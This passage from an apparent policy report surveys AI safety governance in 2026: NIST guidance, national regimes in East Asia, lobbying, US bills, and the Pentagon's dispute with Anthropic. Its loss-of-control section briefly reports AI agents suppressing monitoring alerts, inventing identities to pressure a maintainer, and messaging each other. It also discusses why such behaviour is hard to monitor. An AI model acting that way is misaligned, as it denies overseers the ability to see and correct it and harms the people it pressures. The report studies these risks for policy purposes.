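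NIST's best-known guidance for developers is about managing the risk of people misusing powerful models. The agency published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Groups with different aims say they influenced the changes. The AI Alliance, an industry group, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes in line with its earlier advice, including more detail on when developers should take each step, but still wanted more on risk thresholds. NIST took comments until 15 March 2025. A year later, its *Guidelines* (2024) page still listed the document as a second draft.

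A later document, on automated benchmark tests, has got further. Two teams can give the same model different scores because they allow it different tools or a different number of attempts, so NIST wants evaluators to use methods that others can understand and repeat. The agency asked for comments on a first draft by 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Researchers at Princeton University sent findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

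By July the international network of AI institutes was already referring evaluators to NIST's document. The network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), refers readers to other publications for several problems with testing agents, such as how to set up the sandbox, and lists NIST's document first. This is weak evidence of uptake, because the United States helped found the network and a reference in a guide does not show that anyone ran a test differently. No developer appears to have said publicly that it changed its testing because of the document.

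### Whether joint building can work for broader risks

The nuclear filter had several advantages. NNSA and Anthropic could agree on which conversations were dangerous, so they could label examples and count mistakes. Each could contribute what the other lacked without NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic sharing users' messages. Monitoring customers who ask about nuclear weapons also costs Anthropic little business, because there are few of them.

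Testing for child abuse imagery has most of the same advantages. The criminal law already defines the harm, the IWF knows what offenders make, and the developers control the models. The vulnerability clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026 also has a narrow task, since engineers can check whether a reported software flaw is real. NIST's guidance covers a much wider subject, so its effect is harder to measure. But only the nuclear project has published results, so there is little evidence for a general rule.

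Anthropic thinks the approach can work in other areas of national security. Biological weapons are an obvious candidate, and NIST's restarted group could help. But a short list of indicators would be harder to write for biology, because much of the relevant knowledge is already public and has medical uses.

Loss of control over AI systems is an even harder problem. Officials have no classified information about how models escape supervision, and most of the people who study it work for developers or for groups such as METR. No one could have listed all the warning signs in advance. In 2026, AI agents left each other messages, invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, and submitted visa applications, and some of this surprised their developers. A monitor for loss of control also has to watch a model that may interfere with it, whereas a nuclear filter only has to read what a user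 types. OpenAI has reported that AI agents inside the company suppressed monitoring alerts.

Officials and developers could still work on parts of the problem. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knows what an intrusion into a government network looks like, and developers have records of what their agents did. Together they could define signs that an agent is probing a website without permission, create artificial records to test a monitor, and publish how many intrusions it caught and how many false alarms it raised. They could start with the real cases from 2026.

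Such a monitor alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's tools had already raised alerts, but hacking tests went ahead anyway. A joint project would therefore also have to decide who must stop the agents after an alert and what to check before restarting them. Developers may find that harder to accept than a nuclear filter, because each false alarm would interrupt work they care about.

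## China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore divide safety work between the state and companies in different ways. China requires companies to test and register chatbots before releasing them to the public, but leaves testing for the most severe risks largely up to them. Japan advises companies and can publicly name those that do not cooperate. South Korea has set legal duties for the largest models but postponed the fines for violations. Singapore pairs companies that use AI with specialist testing firms. Few outsiders have checked whether these measures make AI safer.

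### Registering a chatbot in China

Since August 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and image generators with the government and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, compares the process to licensing. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 systems, 238 of them that year.

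Companies prepare in two stages, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A company first assembles records showing that its training data met the rules, its data labellers followed instructions, and it has a plan for monitoring the service. It then tests the model for 31 risks listed in a national standard from April 2025. These risks concern content, discrimination, unfair business practices, individual rights and unreliable service. The model also has to uphold "core socialist values".

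A company cannot legally launch such a service without passing the assessment, so Chinese officials have a power that CAISI and UK AISI lack. But the 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with weapons. A draft from February 2024 had told companies to watch for models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for such dangers. For now, a chatbot could give only approved answers about politics, pass the assessment, and still be able to help someone attack a bank's network.

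Outside experts who graded developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised China's binding requirements to label AI-made content and report incidents. They thought these requirements gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability in some areas than Western companies had.

### Companies on the standards committees

The standard with the 31 risks is officially a recommendation, but companies follow it to get registered, which gives the people who write such standards considerable influence. In December 2024 the industry ministry set up a 41-member AI standards committee. It includes experts from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, SenseTime and Tencent, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024). The committee writes standards on subjects including testing, large models and AI risk, so some members help draft standards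 that apply to their own employers.

TC260, a separate committee under the internet regulator, wrote the standard with the 31 risks. Its new AI safety group first met in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His four vice-chairs also come from state or state-backed bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The group's leadership includes no developers, so the state seems to control safety standards more tightly than industrial ones.

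China's rules on human-like AI companions, in force since July 2026, suggest that officials listen to industry. The final text dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The final text also strengthened protection for children and banned virtual partners for minors, which suggests this was not simple regulatory capture, although it is unclear which companies asked for which changes.

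### Chinese promises about severe risks

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. A new version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the original signed the new one, but DeepSeek did not, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

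The alliance also gives organisations practical advice. In early 2026, regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at government agencies and state-owned companies because of worries about data security. The alliance told organisations to monitor such agents in real time and shut down any that behaved abnormally.

State-backed bodies have described severe dangers in more detail than companies have in their pledges. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, while crossing a red line can lead to limits on its development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The laboratory later tested recent models against these lines, which it had helped set, and reported that none crossed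 a red line.

TC260 updated its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The new version warns that models may take permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that the framework sets no compulsory duties based on a model's capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

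Chinese developers often let anyone download their models' weights, which makes checks on the developer's own service less useful. Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu AI, worked with Concordia AI on guidance about this problem, published in November 2026. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer cannot take back a downloaded model or see how people use it. Users can remove its safeguards with further training, sometimes by accident. The guidance therefore calls for more cautious limits before release than a developer would need for a model it runs itself. It addresses developers in general, so it probably does not count as the safety framework that Z.AI promised at Seoul.

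### What outsiders know about Chinese testing

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". One concern was how often people without technical training could get complete attack code from the models. CAICT did not name most of the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Customers therefore could not tell which ones to avoid, and the developers faced little public pressure to improve them. CAICT added frontier risks to its tests in February 2026, according to Concordia AI.

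SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 models (3.6%), and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released eight sizes of a model and published tests of the largest would be counted as having published tests for only one of the eight. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

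It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but did not publish the results. Only three of the thirteen Chinese developers surveyed by Concordia AI had published any risk evaluation results.

Open weights make outside checks easier, as when CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3. Concordia AI runs its own tests of frontier models. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But Concordia also co-writes the Chinese frameworks, so it is not a complete outsider.

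### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The law sets principles and policies but has few detailed rules and no monetary penalties, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. If a business fails to cooperate, Article 16 lets officials give it guidance and, if they think it necessary, publish its name, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

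If a lender's AI system wrongly rejects loan applicants, officials can ask the company to investigate. A lender that refuses pays no fine under this law, but the government may publicly name it as uncooperative. That threat could work against a well-known Japanese company, but it is weaker against a foreign developer with few Japanese customers, and it works only if officials hear about the problem. It is unclear whether they have named any company yet.

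Japan's government also wants companies to use more AI. Its first AI Basic Plan, from December 2025, aims to make the country the easiest place in the world to develop and deploy AI, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). In March 2026, two ministries updated their voluntary guidelines for businesses to cover AI agents and robots, according to a column by the company TIMEWELL.

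Japan's AI Safety Institute works with private companies and takes part in the joint tests run by the international network of institutes. But its 2025 report listed developing its own ability to evaluate AI as a future goal, so it seems to be well behind UK AISI. TIMEWELL says the Basic Plan would expand the institute to 200 staff. That would help, but the institute would still need developers to give it access to unreleased models.

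### South Korea's duties for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its rules for "high-performance" AI cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. Companies must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on what they have done.

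Other duties cover "high-impact" AI, systems whose mistakes could seriously harm people. Their operators must be able to explain results, let a person intervene and plan how to protect users. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a very large model in a sensitive use can fall under both sets of rules. Large foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google must appoint a representative in South Korea so that officials have someone to contact.

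*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that South Korean officials called the country's duties for frontier AI a world first. The EU's duties for the largest models had already been in effect for more than five months, so the claim is true only if the EU is excluded.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 (Park, 2026), which is negligible for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The ministry has put off both fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year (Yoo, 2026). The delay to investigations may matter more, because without them officials have to rely largely on what companies report.

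The ministry settled much of this before it formally asked for comments on the decree implementing the act. In September 2025 it presented the decree as "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, and announced that it would defer fines. The comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December.

Two days after the comment period ended, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it would keep the decree largely as drafted. It rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Two days left very little time to reconsider the decree, so companies probably had most of their influence during the earlier consultations mentioned in the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial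 Intelligence*. The ministry has not shown which company's request led to which provision.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the decree delays the law's consequences and narrows its reach. It quotes ministry documents saying that the grace period should have an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That criticism is fair for the first year, but a delay can still be useful if companies spend it preparing, and the ministry has opened a support desk to help them. The EU also waited a year before it could fine developers of frontier models. A better test of the South Korean law will be whether officials investigate anyone once the grace period ends.

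### Singapore's testing pairs

Singapore's pilot tested products that businesses had built on AI models. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran it from February 2025 and published the results that May. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the aim as working out good testing practice from real applications.

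Seventeen organisations each submitted an AI application and worked with one or two of 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore. Some organisations found their own partners, and the AI Verify Foundation matched the rest. The applications included an airport assistant, a bank's internal chatbot, a tool for investigating money laundering and one that summarised medical reports. The foundation said almost all were already in use, mostly with a person involved in the work.

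Testers examined the whole application because a safe model can still be part of an unsafe product. A hospital's summarising tool, for example, might use a good model but retrieve the wrong patient's file. The AI Verify Foundation says that connecting a model to an organisation's data and software creates more places for failures. It adds that people can tolerate fewer mistakes from a clinical tool than from a customer-service chatbot, so a single pass mark would not suit both.

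The pilot also found that testing still depended on human experts at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. This makes good testing expensive, particularly for small companies. The government used the findings to write a voluntary starter kit. At first, the kit covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*. The first companies from another group had also joined.

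The participants volunteered, so they may already have been more careful than most businesses. The published findings come from the foundation and other government bodies, and no outsider appears to have measured whether the 17 applications made fewer mistakes afterwards. The pilot also did not test for frontier dangers such as help with weapons. It could still be a useful model for countries that mostly use AI developed elsewhere, since their businesses can test an application without asking the developer for access to an unreleased model.

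| Question | China | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined? | Providers of public chatbots must register; 17 companies signed the 2024 pledges | The law covers all businesses that use AI | The law covers the largest models and high-impact AI, including foreign companies' systems | 17 organisations using AI and 16 testing firms, all volunteers |
| How precise is the duty? | 31 listed risks for registration; no compulsory tests for severe dangers | Low: cooperate with government measures | A clear computing threshold, but general duties | No common duty; the later guide covers four risks |
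| Who checks it? | The internet regulator; CAICT also tests models but withholds most names | Officials, who can advise and name companies | The science ministry, which has put off investigations until at least January 2027 | The testing firm in each pair |
| What conduct changed? | Companies test content before launch; **no independent evidence** that the pledges changed testing for severe risks | Unknown; **no independent evidence** | Unknown; **no independent evidence** | Companies opened their applications to testers; **no independent evidence** of later improvements |
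| Did it last under pressure? | Registration has continued since 2023; DeepSeek did not join the second round of pledges | Untested | The duties survived calls to suspend them, but the ministry delayed fines | More companies joined, but nothing has yet required a costly sacrifice |

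## Lobbying, campaign money and government contracts

Developers and the US government make safety rules together, but each can also hurt the other. Companies lobby legislators, hire former officials and help fund election campaigns. In 2026, two political groups funded by rival AI investors and developers spent over $110 million on the midterm elections. The government is a large customer and can take its business away. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

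### Lobbyists and former officials

AI developers have spent little on lobbying compared with older technology companies. OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic about $700,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported about $24 million.

These figures leave out much of a developer's influence, because officials want to hear from the people who build the models. The day after President Trump signed his June 2026 order on cyber-capable models, OpenAI's Sam Altman visited Congress. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* lists meetings with the Speaker of the House, the Democratic leaders of both chambers and Senator Bernie Sanders, which few campaign groups could arrange.

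People also move between developers and agencies. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for developers. Such hires bring expertise, but an official may go easy on a possible future employer. The White House reportedly went to the other extreme when it forced Collin Burns out of CAISI over his past work for Anthropic.

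### Two campaign funds

Both groups rely on super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the vote.

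| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Aim | Light federal rules instead of differing state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
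| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The win counts are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Both groups concentrated on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

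Leading the Future's best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a June primary for Congress. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The defeat may still frighten other legislators, but it also lost Leading the Future a second donation of $25 million, which Brockman cancelled after protests from OpenAI employees.

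Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, helped elect Scott Wiener to Congress. Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. This does not make SB 53 a bad law, but donations in favor of stricter rules can serve a donor's interests, just as donations against them can.

Candidates can also accept help and then disagree with the donor. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Public opinion may limit the effect of such spending, since two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

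Leading the Future still has an advantage that doesn't appear in the spending totals. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. Opponents can stop a bill at any of these points, so money spent against regulation probably has more effect than the same amount spent for it.

### What research shows about industry influence

The most direct study of regulatory capture in US AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy and what a captured policy would look like. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. The experts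 worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

The interviews show how informed people think influence works but do not measure how much any rule changed. Tran and colleagues, who studied public comments on AI rules, had firmer data but looked at only one channel of influence. Neither study covers private meetings or the campaign money of 2026. There is good reason to think companies shape what officials talk about, but much less evidence on how far this has made the rules worse.

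The lack of a federal law is hard to blame on developers alone. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for more government oversight, while Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies to go ahead and regulate themselves. But legislators could reasonably doubt OpenAI's position, because its president had given $25 million to a group that wanted lighter rules while Altman, the company's chief executive, was asking for compulsory ones.

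### Preemption of state laws

The biggest dispute in Washington has been over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. Developers would save money by following one set of rules, and even more if Congress cancelled the state rules without writing its own.

House Republicans tried something close to this in 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn and failed, as members of both parties defended the states' authority.

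In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026), the order also directed agencies to limit some federal funds, including broadband money, for states with "onerous" laws. The order exempted state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own AI purchases.

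An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI that could support such a claim. The larger states kept legislating despite the threat. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, Illinois required audits in July 2026, and California passed two more laws in September. Smaller states that depend more on broadband grants may have been more cautious, but this is hard to measure because there is no record of bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

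The White House argues, in a statement quoted by Maui Now, that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine innovation and the US position against China. Senator Brian Schatz and other Democrats, who introduced a bill to repeal the order, replied that Congress should not punish states for acting first. The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety, where the New York and California laws are now similar.

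Congress could pair federal safety rules with limits on state laws, as proposed in the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would suspend, for three years, state laws specifically about developing AI models.

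That would be a much heavier penalty than California's $1 million per violation. But states could not respond to a new danger during those three years, even if federal officials enforced the act badly. Labour groups and AI safety advocates criticised the draft for this reason, among others.

Under another U.S. House bill, *The Frontier Act* (July 2026), federally licensed organisations would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate. This would go further than the compliance audits in Illinois.

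Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026, so the state laws remain in force. Democrats won the House in November, but Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, still wants any federal standard to deal with state laws. Supporters of compulsory testing may therefore have to accept some preemption of those laws in exchange.

### The bill that the Senate blocked

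On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill on compulsory testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). He sought unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz objected.

The September bill is separate from the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Warner introduced in July. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) is the source for the September bill's terms.

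| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the model | The NSA, with the model's weights | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| How long before release | 21 days | At least 45 days |
| What officials can do next | Share guidance that the developer may ignore | Set enforceable technical standards and security controls |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

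The July bill would fine a developer at least $100,000 a day for releasing a model without giving the NSA access. The law firm King & Spalding called it a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The September bill went further because developers would have to follow the board's standards. It is unclear whether the board could have stopped a particular release.

Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Cruz replied that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said Congress should not legislate hastily.

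The way the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June gives some support to Cruz's worry about official discretion. But officials did that without any testing law, and a statute with published standards could give a developer more grounds for appeal than it has now.

The vote is also a poor measure of how many senators oppose compulsory testing. Cruz said he shared concerns about safety and was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Republican Josh Hawley wants compulsory testing. Two weeks earlier, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Republican Rand Paul had blocked another Republican's bill, which would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Paul objected that the requirement might cover search engines and medical software.

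### Why OpenAI asked for compulsory review

Altman took OpenAI's plan for federal oversight, which included mandatory review of models, to Congress in June. Semafor reports that OpenAI also adopted "reverse federalism", the position that Congress should build on state laws, including Illinois's, instead of overriding them.

One explanation is that OpenAI wanted an advantage. It already gave models to CAISI, so a law would require little more of it but would bind competitors that had promised less. Reviews also favour large companies. If a review cost $5 million, that would be 0.025% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion, but 10% for a start-up with $50 million.

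Developers of open models cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, so before release they would have to fix everything the reviewers found, while OpenAI could fix its main models later.

This explanation depends on which models the law covers. If it covers only the most capable ones, most start-ups are exempt, and the cost falls on rivals such as Google and Meta. The extra burden on open models may also be justified, since their flaws are harder to fix.

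OpenAI may also have been sincerely worried. Anthropic, a direct competitor, proposed mandatory outside testing the same month, and OpenAI's support for the Illinois law went against the industry's usual demand for preemption. Still, OpenAI risked little by making the proposal in June, because few people expected Congress to act before the election. The company had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, when stricter rules were much closer to becoming law.

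OpenAI could want both safety and an advantage over its competitors, and it is unclear from the public evidence which matters more to it. Better evidence would be whether it accepts exemptions for small developers whose models pose little danger, and a reviewer with the power to delay its own releases. A company that mainly wants safety should accept both, while one that mainly wants an advantage would resist them.

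### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's strongest leverage comes from buying AI and from restricting what its contractors buy. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first frontier developer on classified government networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

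Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label officials had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

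The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. If Anthropic can train Claude to refuse some tasks, the model might also refuse in the middle of an operation. Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions, but says his two exceptions concern broad areas of use. He also argues current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

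Both positions are reasonable as contract terms, and the Pentagon could have bought another company's model instead. The legal dispute is about whether it could also label Anthropic a risk. Hegseth applied the label under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 27 August. She found that the statute behind it, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", did not fit a company openly enforcing its contract. She also found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

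The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September. The statute behind it covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that a good motive made no difference. The court also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at hostile or deceptive conduct and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

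Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

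### Whether a developer can still refuse

Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is an advocate's phrase, but the majority's reasoning does apply very broadly. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and developers have promised governments such safeguards since 2023. If a model refused to answer a military laboratory's questions about pathogens, the Pentagon could describe that refusal as manipulation too.

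If a developer declined an NSA request for early access to a model under the June 2026 order, declining would not by itself count as manipulating a product. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, could still apply the label by citing the model's ordinary refusals. The developer would then have to prove that retaliation was the real reason, which Anthropic failed to do in Washington.

There is no public case of the Pentagon labelling a company a supply chain risk for refusing a safety test. The label does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), although some contractors may drop its products altogether as a precaution. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security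 risk branding*. The company has still kept both restrictions, and the court noted that its reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller developer with a few large defence customers might have dropped them.

The case therefore weakens a company's freedom to refuse but does not end it. It also gives developers a reason to avoid Pentagon work, since a company has less to lose if the military does not use its products. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a developer could openly enforce contract limits without risking this label, but the Commerce Department could still use export controls against the developer, as it did with Fable 5.
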